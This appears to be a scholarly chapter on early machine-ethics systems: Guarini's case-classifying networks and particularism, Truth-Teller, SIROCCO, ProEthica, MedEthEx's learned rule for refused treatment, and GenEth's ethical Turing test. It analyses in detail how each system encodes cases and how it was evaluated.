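The labels also limit what the network can show. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that killing a dying patient in agony with a quick lethal injection can be better than stopping treatment and letting death come slowly. If a case set's author never labels a killing as permissible where the matching case of allowing to die is impermissible, nothing in the labels would lead the network to learn that killing can be the better act. A finding that killing always counts against an act would then be evidence of the author's verdicts, but very weak evidence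 about whether moral learning in general needs contributory standards.

Dancy distinguishes two versions of holism. In the extreme version, a feature is a reason only in a context. In the moderate version, which he holds, a feature can have a default direction that the context may reverse or cancel. Guarini adds a third view, which he calls *ultra holism*, that each case counts as an indivisible whole.

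Guarini's argument against ultra holism is convincing. If the parts of a case make no difference of their own, all cases are equally similar to one another, and a learner has no basis for classifying a new one. The regular positions of cases in the network also count against ultra holism. But Dancy does not hold that view, so these objections do not refute his position.

Guarini's argument against extreme holism is that a learner with no default directions would have to store every case separately, like entries in a table. If the learner applied what a feature had contributed in old cases to new ones, it would be using defaults, and extreme holism would become moderate holism.

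This conclusion is premature, because context-dependence can itself be regular. Keeping to the left side of the road has no default moral direction, since it is right where other drivers keep left and wrong where they keep right. Someone who has learned this pattern can apply it to roads they have never seen. A neural network with hidden units can learn such patterns too. But the example doesn't help the particularist much, since a generalist can state the pattern as "follow the local convention". It shows only that learning from cases does not require each feature to have a default direction.

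Guarini's argument for moderate holism relies on intuitions about cases, not on the network. In these cases, a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version, the only way to save everyone is to kill him. In another, wounding him gravely is enough. In a third, someone only has to ask him to try a little harder. Killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to try harder. If saving many lives cancelled the reason against killing, nothing would count against killing him, and it ought to resemble the harmless request. The more natural explanation is that the reason against killing remains and the lives saved outweigh it.

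He uses the same example against Dancy's way of identifying defaults, under which a feature needs explaining only when it departs from its default direction. Guarini finds that when he tells colleagues that killing still counts against a justified act, they often ask him to explain why. If they are right to ask, a feature can need explaining even when it keeps its default direction.

Dancy could give up that test and keep his main claim. He can also accept that killing counts against the act in the cave, since under moderate holism a feature can keep its default direction in any number of cases but need not do so in all of them. In its notes, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* suggests testing more broadly whether killing explains judgments of similarity across a wide range of cases, including killings of guilty and blameless people and killings that are permissible overall. Success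 across that range would give some reason to accept a short contributory standard, though a particularist could still look for an exception outside it.

The classifier's internal states do not settle this narrower dispute. Guarini says that he had not analysed them enough to tell whether some features amplify or weaken others. He also describes a possible position between the two camps, in which moral learning depends on features tending strongly to count in one direction, but the exceptions are too numerous to list and use in an argument. The tendencies would support generalism, and the exceptions would support particularism. He does not claim that his network works like this, and its vocabulary of 18 phrases leaves little scope for so many exceptions.

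## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: existing cases encoded by hand

Guarini's networks gave a verdict on every case but could not compare two cases or explain the difference between them. Ten years before he presented the first network, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh had a program, Truth-Teller, that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It produces a few paragraphs on how the dilemmas are alike and how they differ, but gives no verdict on either. Ashley and McLaren (1995) wanted its comparisons to draw on abstract reasons and principles while still reflecting the particular circumstances of each case.

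McLaren and Ashley's *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995) describes ethics, like law, as a "weak analytic domain", a field in which people have to justify their decisions but cannot prove them correct. McLaren and Ashley were working towards a procedure that the medical ethicist Carson Strong had proposed in 1988. Strong's reasoner first identifies the relevant principles and duties, then the available options, then how cases of this type can differ morally. For each option, the reasoner finds a paradigm case in which that option would be justified, and finally asks which paradigm the current case most resembles.

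The last step yields a verdict because each paradigm already has an option attached. Truth-Teller only compares stories, which end in a question and are encoded without the right answer.

### Two short stories and ten reasons

In one story, Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, has a client who needs a complex transaction of a kind Victor has never handled. Should he tell the client about his inexperience? In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and finds out halfway through the season that Sammie, the star player, is three months over the age limit. Should Terry ignore this?

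McLaren and Ashley do not say where they found these stories, which read like the cards in Scruples, a 1980s party game about everyday dilemmas. A third story, in which a murderer asks Josh where his neighbour Judy lives, is a modern version of an example Kant discussed in 1797.

The program receives each story as a hand-built representation rather than as text. The representation lists the person who must decide, the person who would hear the truth, anyone else affected, the relationships between them, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The relationships come from a list of about 80, grouped under broader types such as high-trust and authority relations. All the reasons fall under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm, four general reasons that McLaren and Ashley adapted from Sissela Bok's book *Lying*.

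| | Reasons to tell the truth | Reasons to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know about his inexperience; avoiding possible future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Money for Victor; professional status for Victor |
| Terry | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

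The encoders supplied all six of Victor's reasons, none of which appear in his story. They also specified who benefits from each reason and whether an ethical principle supports it. These are sensible guesses about what a thoughtful person would consider, but they make up a good part of the moral analysis, and the program starts only after they have been entered.

### Comparing Victor with Terry

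Truth-Teller first aligns the two cases by matching their reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and in Terry's case the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons are different, but both come under fairness, so the program links them at that more general level. Terry's reason to set an example for children has no match in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

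The next phase qualifies each reason. The client's right to know gets high ratings for trust and duty because a client depends on a professional adviser. Terry's relationship with the players on other teams gets only average ratings.

| Qualifier | Client's right to know (Victor) | Rules of the game (Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality of consequences | Average | Average |
| Trust | High | Average |
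| Duty | High | Average |
| Supported by a principle | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |

The program then counts reason X as stronger than reason Y if X has more critical consequences, or if X ranks higher on at least one of the other four qualifiers and lower on none. Victor's reason ranks higher on trust and duty and equal on the rest, so it is stronger.

This rule needs no numerical weights and can leave two reasons unranked, whereas Guarini's network always outputs a single number. If one reason is altruistic but involves little trust, and the other is selfish but involves a great deal of trust, neither is stronger unless one has more serious consequences.

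As worded, the rule can contradict itself. If X involves more trust, Y has graver consequences, and they are otherwise equal, the first half of the rule makes Y stronger and the second half makes X stronger. Comparing criticality first, and the other qualifiers only when criticality is equal, would remove the contradiction.

In the third phase, which McLaren and Ashley call marshalling, the program sorts the pair into one of five types and selects what to present. The types depend on whether the cases share reasons on both sides, on one side or on neither, and on whether their consequences are similarly grave or too different to compare. Victor and Terry share general reasons both for telling the truth (fairness) and for keeping quiet (producing benefit). The program therefore presents the similarities first, then presents arguments about whether Victor or Terry has the better case for telling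 the truth.

In the last phase it generates the text. For Victor, there is one argument, that fairness weighs more heavily between a lawyer and a client. For Terry, there are four:

- Telling the truth would set an example of honesty for children.
- The advantage gained by keeping quiet is probably small.
- Principles support all of Terry's reasons for telling the truth, while Victor has an unprincipled one, to establish goodwill.
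- Terry's reasons for telling the truth are all altruistic, while Victor has a selfish one, to establish goodwill.

The third and fourth arguments both depend on the goodwill entry in Victor's list, so both would have disappeared if the encoders had left it out. It is also odd that goodwill weakens Victor's case at all. A selfish motive may make his honesty less admirable, but the benefit to business is no reason against telling the client. The program does not separate how well an action is supported from how pure the person's motives would be.

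The text also leaves out two entries that would have helped Victor's side. By telling the truth, Victor could spare his client an unknown future harm, which is arguably the best reason for a lawyer to admit inexperience, and Terry has no matching reason to tell the truth. Terry also has a reason for silence that Victor lacks, since the news would distress Sammie. So the tally of one argument against four depends on what the program selected as well as on what the encoders entered.

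Even a perfect comparison would not settle whether Victor or Terry should tell the truth. Victor could have a stronger case for honesty than Terry, and both could still be obliged to tell the truth. To reach a verdict from the comparison, someone would already have to know what one of them should do.

The program's output is quite different when it compares Victor with Josh. Because a life is at risk in Josh's dilemma, the program treats the two dilemmas as difficult to compare and begins with the difference in stakes. It then lists Victor's less critical reasons on each side, without arguing about which man has the stronger reasons to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley offer this contrast as evidence that the program adapts to context, since Victor's encoding is the same in both comparisons.

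### How five ethicists graded the comparisons

Because there were no verdicts to check, McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the texts. In the first experiment, the ethicists received 20 Truth-Teller comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with one comparison by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. They knew that the set contained both program-written and human-written texts, but not how many of each. They graded each text from 1 to 10, as if it were an undergraduate's short answer, and were asked to overlook clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance.

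In a second experiment, they graded five comparisons between Victor's case and other cases, giving one set of marks for all five together.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One of the two human texts received the highest marks, 9, 8.8 and 8.8, so from the human average, the other must have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley were encouraged by this but acknowledged that two human texts were too few, and that the people and the program had not compared the same pairs. They concluded that the program's comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as a person's.

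That reading is fair, with some reservations about the graders. Strong, one of the five, had himself proposed the kind of method the researchers hoped to build, although this could as easily have made him stricter as kinder. It would also have been hard to hide the authorship, because a law professor would be unlikely to write that two episodes "abstractly share one reason".

McLaren and Ashley suggest that the marks rose in the second experiment partly because one case stayed fixed, which let graders see the program respond to context. This is plausible, but the graders were also marking a set rather than single texts, and it is easier to forgive a weak comparison when the other four are better.

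In their written comments, several graders objected that the program never considered hypothetical variations of a case, as a casuist would by supposing that Victor had a more experienced partner to check his work. They also doubted some of the abstract matches. One questioned a link between professional status and financial gain under the general heading of producing benefit. McLaren and Ashley wondered whether the hierarchy needed a narrower heading, such as selfish job benefits, or whether people think in terms of exact matches. In either case, the objection was to how the researchers had arranged the reasons, so a better comparison procedure would not answer it.

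A small collection of encoded stories yields more tests here than in Guarini's work, because *n* stories produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Twenty stories would give 190 comparisons, but these would not be independent, since a doubtful entry in Victor's list would affect all 19 that involve him.

### Cases that an engineering board had already decided

For SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley turned to cases with published decisions from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body. Its Board of Ethical Review interprets the society's code of ethics. NSPE says it set up the board in June 1954 because engineers and state societies kept asking what the code required in specific circumstances. The board's seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president, give opinions on real and hypothetical situations but do not judge accusations against particular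 engineers. By NSPE's count, there are now more than 650 opinions.

The board often reasons from its own earlier opinions. EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a training text, reproduces one opinion that refers back to Case 82-5. In that case, an engineer at a large defence company documented excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected his reports. The board decided that he had no duty to keep pressing for a change of policy or to take his concerns to the authorities, but that he had a right to do so as a matter of conscience. It noted that the case involved wasted public money and no danger to public health or safety.

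The board's point was that the engineer was free to choose between going to the authorities and staying silent. Guarini's two labels could not express that verdict, because both actions are permissible and both would get a 1.

The case also illustrates the idea behind SIROCCO. An *intensional* definition gives the conditions for belonging to a category, such as divisibility by two for even numbers, while an *extensional* definition lists the members. Nobody can deduce from a general duty to protect the public whether an engineer must report a subcontractor's overspending. Case 82-5 settles that question for one set of facts, and each later opinion adds another. After studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions, McLaren and Ashley came to believe that the explanations in them gradually define the principles extensionally, as they report in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined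 Principles and Cases*. They call this *operationalizing* a principle, or making it specific enough to apply.

This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over particularism. The board constantly cites principles, as a generalist would expect. But if McLaren and Ashley are right, someone who knew the wording of the code but none of the cases would understand rather little of what the code requires.

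### Putting an opinion into a restricted language

SIROCCO stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, intended it to help engineers and students analyse new cases by finding decided cases and the code provisions the board had applied. An engineer and the board may describe the same event in quite different words, so the program needs both accounts in a common form. The paper describes a "limited but expressive" language for this purpose and a web tool that helped people enter cases consistently.

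A simplified encoding of Case 82-5 might look like this (the wording is only illustrative):

1. The engineer works for the defence company.
2. The engineer documents excessive costs and delays by subcontractors.
3. The engineer reports them to the employer.
4. The employer rejects the reports.
5. Question: must the engineer take the matter further?

Even this short list required several decisions. An encoder could describe the second event as poor work, wasted money or a breach of contract, and each description would make the case resemble a different group of precedents. A more serious difficulty is that the board considered it important that the public was not endangered. A list of events does not naturally include what did not happen, so the encoder has to notice that this fact matters and add it.

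The encoder would probably notice because the board's opinion mentions it. That helps with old cases but could make the program look better in a test than it is. Someone who has read the board's discussion may unintentionally encode the facts that the board found decisive and omit the rest. The board's own statement of the facts is also selective. An engineer with a new problem has no opinion to read and might describe the same situation without mentioning public safety. A strict test would therefore give encoders only the bare facts, preferably as the engineer first reported them.

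The web tool could make two encoders more likely to choose the same term for the same event, but they still had to decide for themselves which events belonged in the case.

### Predicting what the board would cite

Given a new case in the restricted language, SIROCCO searches for relevant past cases and provisions of the code. Its distinctive feature is that it uses a record of how the board connected principles to facts. Suppose an engineer finds that a supplier has overcharged a city for bridge repairs, and an employer refuses to act. A search for similar wording would favour other cases about bridges and suppliers. But if the board applied a provision in a past case because an employer rejected a warning, SIROCCO can use that record to give the employer's refusal more weight than the bridge.

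McLaren and Ashley report that SIROCCO, which used this record, predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately than competing methods that did not. They checked the predictions against the provisions and precedents that the board itself had cited.

Retrieval researchers usually score such suggestions by *precision*, the share of suggestions that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct items that the program found. If the board cited four provisions, and a program suggested five of which three were among them, its precision would be 3/5 and its recall 3/4. A common way to combine the two is the F-measure:

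F = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

A score of this kind can understate the program's performance, because the board has no reason to cite every precedent that bears on a case. If the program finds a useful one that the board's members forgot or thought redundant, it counts as a mistake. But the score measures only agreement with the board about which precedents are relevant. Two people can agree that Case 82-5 is the right precedent and still disagree about whether the next engineer has a duty to report.

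The comparison with rival methods is more informative because it scores all the methods against the same imperfect answer key. If SIROCCO does better with the record of the board's reasoning than other programs do without it, the record probably contains something useful about how the board applies its principles. That supports the hypothesis about extensional definition, at least for a single board that consistently cites its own earlier opinions. It offers less support for the idea that ethical principles in general get their content this way, since families and friends don't keep written opinions they can cite.

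The board's opinions have an advantage over verdicts that a programmer writes for an experiment, because several experienced people reached them, for published reasons, before anyone thought of giving them to a program. But they interpret one profession's code, and the code changes. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because both the code and the law have changed. In 1978, for example, the US Supreme Court found that the society's ban on competitive bidding broke antitrust law. An opinion that enforced the ban could be the closest match to a new case and still be bad advice, so a retrieval program needs a way to identify precedents that are no longer valid.

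### Why the programs leave the decision to people

Neither program recommends an action. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren (2006) asks whether machines can support people in ethical reasoning or even replace them, and gives reasons why ethical reasoning is hard to program. Ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction. Philosophers have never agreed on a single theory, and programming any of their theories requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. People's ethical beliefs are also varied, poorly understood and often tied to religion.

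These difficulties do not all count equally against a machine that decides. The trouble with deduction rules out only programs that deduce their verdicts, which Guarini's network did not do. Disagreement about theory is also a problem for human advisers, and Jonsen and Toulmin had seen commissioners agree on cases while disagreeing about principles. The last reason seems the strongest. If a patient's decision about treatment depends on a religious belief, a program that gives a verdict must give that belief some weight, and its designers will have chosen the weight before knowing anything about the patient.

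A program that only compares or retrieves cases can leave the verdict to the person with the problem, but it can still influence them. A reader who sees one argument for Victor and four for Terry will probably lean towards Terry, and an engineer who receives three precedents may never look for a fourth. Omitting the verdict removes the program's most visible moral judgment, but people have already made others in choosing which reasons to list and which facts to encode.

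McLaren planned to use one of the two models as the basis for an intelligent tutor in ethics. In a classroom, the lack of a verdict is an advantage because the student has to supply one. A student can also question how the program matches one reason with another, as Truth-Teller's graders did.

### ProEthica and the cost of encoding

Encoding cases by hand is slow and requires understanding both the ethics and the program's language. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) use large language models for much of this work. Their system, from Drexel University, analyses professional dilemmas against codes and precedents, and currently handles engineering cases. They designed it for ethics committees, which they think lack structured tools for identifying the ethical concepts in a complicated story and comparing them with earlier decisions.

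The language model extracts nine types of component from the text: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. In Case 82-5, "engineer" would be a role, the employer's rejection of the reports an event, and loyalty to the employer perhaps an obligation. The model is restricted to components that fit an *ontology*, a formal set of definitions for the concepts in a field. The system then uses case-based reasoning to find precedents and similar situations. It also records where each component came from, so a committee member who doubts an obligation can trace it to its source.

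The ontology can catch a badly formed component, such as an event entered as a role, but it is less likely to catch a well-formed one that is morally mistaken. For example, "The engineer must report wasted public money to the authorities" is a well-formed obligation, but the board in Case 82-5 held that the engineer had no such duty. A language model now makes the kind of judgment that Truth-Teller's encoders made when they gave Victor six reasons, and people are left to check it.

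Rauch and Weber's abstract describes ProEthica's design but gives no test results. One useful test would be to have experienced people encode the same cases independently and see whether ProEthica's encodings differ from theirs more than theirs differ from one another. Another would be to reword a story without changing its facts and check whether ProEthica extracts the same components. Opinions that the board has not yet published would be the best material for either test, because a language model may have been trained on the older ones and the board's conclusions about them.

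## MedEthEx: a medical principle learned from four cases

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx with the computer scientist Chris Armen in 2005 and 2006. Unlike McLaren and Ashley's programs, which leave the verdict to the user, MedEthEx gives a verdict, but only for one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

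The team's first program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person affected by an action, the user estimated the pleasure or displeasure, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers, added up the results for everyone and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists find wrong.

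Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen favored Ross's theory of general duties, but Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty was stronger in a given case. They worried that this would let people rationalize whatever they felt like doing. MedEthEx was an attempt to learn the missing decision procedure from cases.

### Scoring the two options

The team used the four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* rather than Ross's seven duties. The dilemma involves three of the four principles: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Each option gets a score on each of these three duties.

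| Score | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Probably prevents severe harm | Probably improves quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision fully autonomous |
| +1 | Probably prevents some harm | Probably improves it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision less than fully autonomous |
| 0 | No likely effect | No likely effect | Not used |
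| −1 | Probably leads to some preventable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Probably leads to severe preventable harm | Gives up a significant improvement | Not used |

A fully autonomous decision requires that the patient understand the medical situation well enough. The decision must also be free of external pressures, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The lowest autonomy score is unused because nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on the patient.

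Health workers answer the program's questions about the patient, and the program converts their answers into these scores. The questions follow sequences that the team based on ethicists' knowledge.

In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection. He will probably die without it, but his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The verdict is to accept his decision.

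| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The learning program's only information about the patient is the bottom row, (−4, −4, 3). The negative numbers represent the duties that favour trying again, and the positive number represents the duty that favours accepting the refusal. The case of a patient who refused the same antibiotic after long reflection on how he wanted to die would have the same three numbers.

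The team encoded three more cases in this way, always subtracting the scores of the worse option from those of the better one:

| Case | Situation | Verdict | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| 2 | Refuses medicine that would only relieve the symptoms of a passing virus, after hearing false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
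| 3 | Has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he is free of cancer | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4 | Has a large facial growth and refuses safe surgery, apparently because depression has resigned him to life as an outcast | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The program also received each case in reverse, as an example of a wrong verdict. For case 1, this was (4, 4, −3). The program therefore had eight examples but only four moral judgments.

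### Learning a rule by narrowing and widening it

*Inductive logic programming* searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. A rule *covers* an example if the example meets the rule's conditions. The finished rule must cover all the right examples and none of the wrong ones.

In MedEthEx, the conditions are minimum values for the three differences. The program starts with minimums so low that the rule covers everything. It raises them to exclude wrong examples, and if this also excludes a right one, it adds an alternative set of minimums to bring that example back. Working through the four cases by hand shows how this produces the published rule:

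1. All three minimums start at −4. The rule covers case 1 but also its reverse, (4, 4, −3). Case 1 is higher than its reverse only on autonomy, so the minimum for autonomy rises to −2.
2. The reverse of case 2, (0, 2, −2), still passes. The minimum for autonomy rises to −1.
3. The reverse of case 3, (−2, −2, 2), passes as well. Excluding it while keeping case 1 takes a minimum of 3 for autonomy, which leaves out cases 2 and 3. Each gets an alternative of its own. For case 2, the minimum is −1 for both avoiding harm and autonomy. For case 3, it is 1 for avoiding harm and −2 for autonomy.
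4. The reverse of case 4, (0, −4, 2), passes the alternative made for case 2, which therefore gains a minimum of −3 for doing good. Case 4 itself passes none of the alternatives, so it gets a fourth.

The result is that one option is preferable to the other if any of these is true:

- Its advantage on autonomy is at least 3.
- Its differences are at least −1 on avoiding harm, −3 on doing good and −1 on autonomy.
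- Its differences are at least 1 on avoiding harm and −2 on autonomy.
- Its differences are at least 3 on doing good and −2 on autonomy.

Under the learned principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or give up a large benefit. Otherwise, they should accept it.

Anderson and colleagues chose this method partly because they thought fixed weights could not express how the duties relate, and their training cases confirm this. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, while case 3 requires *h* + *b* > *a*. No weights can satisfy both.

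But the conflict depends on the scale. A fully autonomous decision scores only one point more than a doubtful one, though the difference matters so much. If following a fully autonomous decision scored +9 instead of +2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce every verdict the learned rule gives in this dilemma. The better argument for logical rules is that people can read them. A doctor who disagrees with MedEthEx can find the line that produced the verdict, which nobody could do with Guarini's network.

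### Why four cases were enough for eighteen

A refusal can put three levels of harm and three levels of benefit at stake, and it can be fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule learned from four of them also covered the other 14. For the nine fully autonomous refusals, it always recommends accepting. For the other nine, it gives these verdicts:

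| If the health worker accepts the refusal | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Most of the 14 follow from the training cases without any machine learning. Case 1 has the maximum harm and benefit on the scale at stake, and the verdict is still to accept the refusal, so accepting a fully autonomous refusal must also be right when less is at stake. That settles eight cases. Anderson and Anderson describe one of them in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), in which a patient's religion forbids an antibiotic that would prevent only mild complications. By the same reasoning, case 2 settles the case with neither harm nor benefit at stake, and case 3 settles the three with more harm,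 more benefit or both at stake.

In the two remaining cases, accepting a doubtful refusal would lead to some or severe harm but no loss of benefit. An example might be a patient who refuses a tetanus injection because of a false rumour. The program had to go beyond its training in these cases, and it recommended trying again because no wrong example had required it to set a minimum for doing good in the third alternative.

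Anderson and colleagues say the principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. Their four verdicts do not show this, because they also fit a rule that treats harm and benefit alike. Such a rule could give one point for some harm and two for severe harm, and score benefits the same way. It would recommend challenging a doubtful refusal when the total reaches two. Case 2 has one point, and cases 3 and 4 have two each.

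This rule disagrees with the learned one in only one of the 18 cases, where the refusal is doubtful and involves some harm but no loss of benefit. The extra weight on harm therefore came from how the program fills gaps in its training. That weight may well be right, but the support for Ross depends on how ethicists would judge that case.

Anderson and colleagues checked the 14 verdicts against answers from the same sources as the four training verdicts. These sources were Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's book *Deciding for Others*, of which they cited ten pages, and the intuitions of "our project's ethicist", Susan Anderson. The 2009 article says the book discusses *similar* cases, so someone still had to match its examples to the 18 combinations of scores. No separate panel judged the 14 cases. The check shows that the rule agrees with the judgments the team had adopted, but it cannot reveal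 a mistake in those judgments.

Choosing the training cases also required a good understanding of the dilemma. Of the fully autonomous refusals, case 1 is the hardest to accept, and cases 2, 3 and 4 lie close to the line between accepting a refusal and trying again. If all four cases had been fully autonomous refusals, the program would have learned nothing about when to try again.

Anderson and colleagues planned to test the principle in other dilemmas with the same three duties. The Andersons reused it in EthEl, a system that decides when to remind elderly patients to take medication and when to tell a supervisor about a refusal. They treated telling the supervisor as equivalent to trying again, so the dilemma kept its structure. EthEl acts on its verdicts instead of offering advice, so a mistake in the principle would matter more.

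In some other dilemmas, the rule would contradict itself. Suppose a doctor must choose between treatments A and B, which respect the patient's wishes equally. A is better by 2 on avoiding harm, and B is better by 4 on doing good. The rule's third line makes A preferable, and its fourth line makes B preferable. This cannot happen when a patient refuses treatment, because harm and benefit never favor different options there. The team expected to refine the rule as new cases exposed problems, but each refinement would need another verdict from an ethicist.

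### The appeal to consensus

Anderson and colleagues say the system can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree about particular dilemmas. The Andersons do not expect a machine to settle questions that divide ethicists. The group's website, Machine Ethics, lists consensus as the first step of its method, before finding the relevant features, combining them into a principle and applying it.

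In 2009, Anderson and Anderson gave three replies to the worry that ethicists might not agree. They argued that disputes over issues such as abortion draw attention away from the many settled questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. Describing a disputed case precisely may resolve the dispute, or at least show what it is about. And if ethicists cannot agree on how to act in some area, machines should probably not act there.

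These are reasonable grounds for using a consensus where one exists, but they do not show that one exists about the 18 cases. The 2006 paper says that the views of the project's ethicist reflect a general consensus, and the 2009 article says "We believe there's a consensus", but neither cites a survey. The lack of a survey hardly matters for case 1, since a competent adult's right to refuse treatment is among the most settled points in medical ethics.

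The verdict in Case 2 is less secure. The patient has refused medicine because he believes a false rumour about it. By the team's own definition, a fully autonomous decision requires sufficient understanding, so telling him the truth would seem to make his choice more autonomous. But MedEthEx scores trying again as −1 for autonomy in every case, and the verdict here is to accept his refusal. Many doctors would think they should at least correct him. If trying again includes correcting him, both the score and the verdict are doubtful.

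Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to the treatment of autonomy on different grounds. They see no reason why the value of a person's autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain from violating it. In their example, a company sends an innocent manager to prison through false testimony in order to raise its share price. If 10,000 people each gain one point of benefit, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh them, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

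This would be a serious problem for a program that adds up scores, as Jeremy did, but MedEthEx does not. Under its rule, no amount of harm or lost benefit justifies challenging a fully autonomous refusal, because every line of the rule that could favour trying again limits how much worse trying again may be for the patient's autonomy. A program of this kind could protect the manager in the same way if it were trained on a case with that verdict. The researchers would have to supply the verdict, though, and Hooker and Kim also object to relying on ethicists' intuitions.

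The Andersons are quoted as saying in 2011 that ethicists' intuitions supplied both how far each action satisfied or violated a duty and which action was preferable. The input and the answer therefore came from the same kind of judgment. An ethicist who already thinks that a patient's refusal should stand may find it easier to see the refusal as fully autonomous, and the case will then fit the principle.

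### GenEth and its ethical Turing test

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties and fixed ranges of scores. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) describes learning features and duties, as well as principles, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that does this for any dilemma with two options.

An ethicist using GenEth enters a case, names the features that matter, says to what degree each is present and gives the verdict. If two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist then has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale to rate the existing features. Guarini's first network could not detect such contradictions.

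One of GenEth's dilemmas is whether an automatic system should take control of a car from the driver. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the correct action is given as leaving the driver in control. In another, the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason, and the system should take over. From six such cases, GenEth learned a rule that enforcing the speed limit can justify taking over, unless doing so would make imminent harm to people more likely.

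To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test." Alan Turing's original test judged a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. In the Andersons' version, ethicists and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched GenEth's.

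One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The others agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the project's ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112, or about 85%, still well above the roughly half expected from guessing between two options.

About 60% of the questions were training cases. They provide little evidence about generalization, since GenEth had already received the answers, but they are relevant to the question of authorship because disagreement from outside ethicists would mean something was wrong with the ground truth. Only the other 11 questions tested the principles on new cases, and the four outside ethicists gave 44 answers to them.

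Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority agreed with GenEth on every question, which they take as evidence of a consensus. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions had two disagreements and five had one. The project's ethicist, who had helped to build the system, never disagreed. On the six questions with two disagreements, the four outside ethicists were therefore evenly split, and the majority depended on the project ethicist's vote.

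The test improves on MedEthEx, where nobody outside the project had judged the 18 cases as a set. All four outside ethicists gave the same answer as the program on 17 of the 28 questions, and three of the four did on another five, so the verdicts are unlikely to be one person's eccentric opinions. But four people are a small sample, and the Andersons do not say how they chose them.

The Andersons think they could raise the score by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more directly. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also draw the ethicists' attention to the features the program uses and away from anything the encoding left out.

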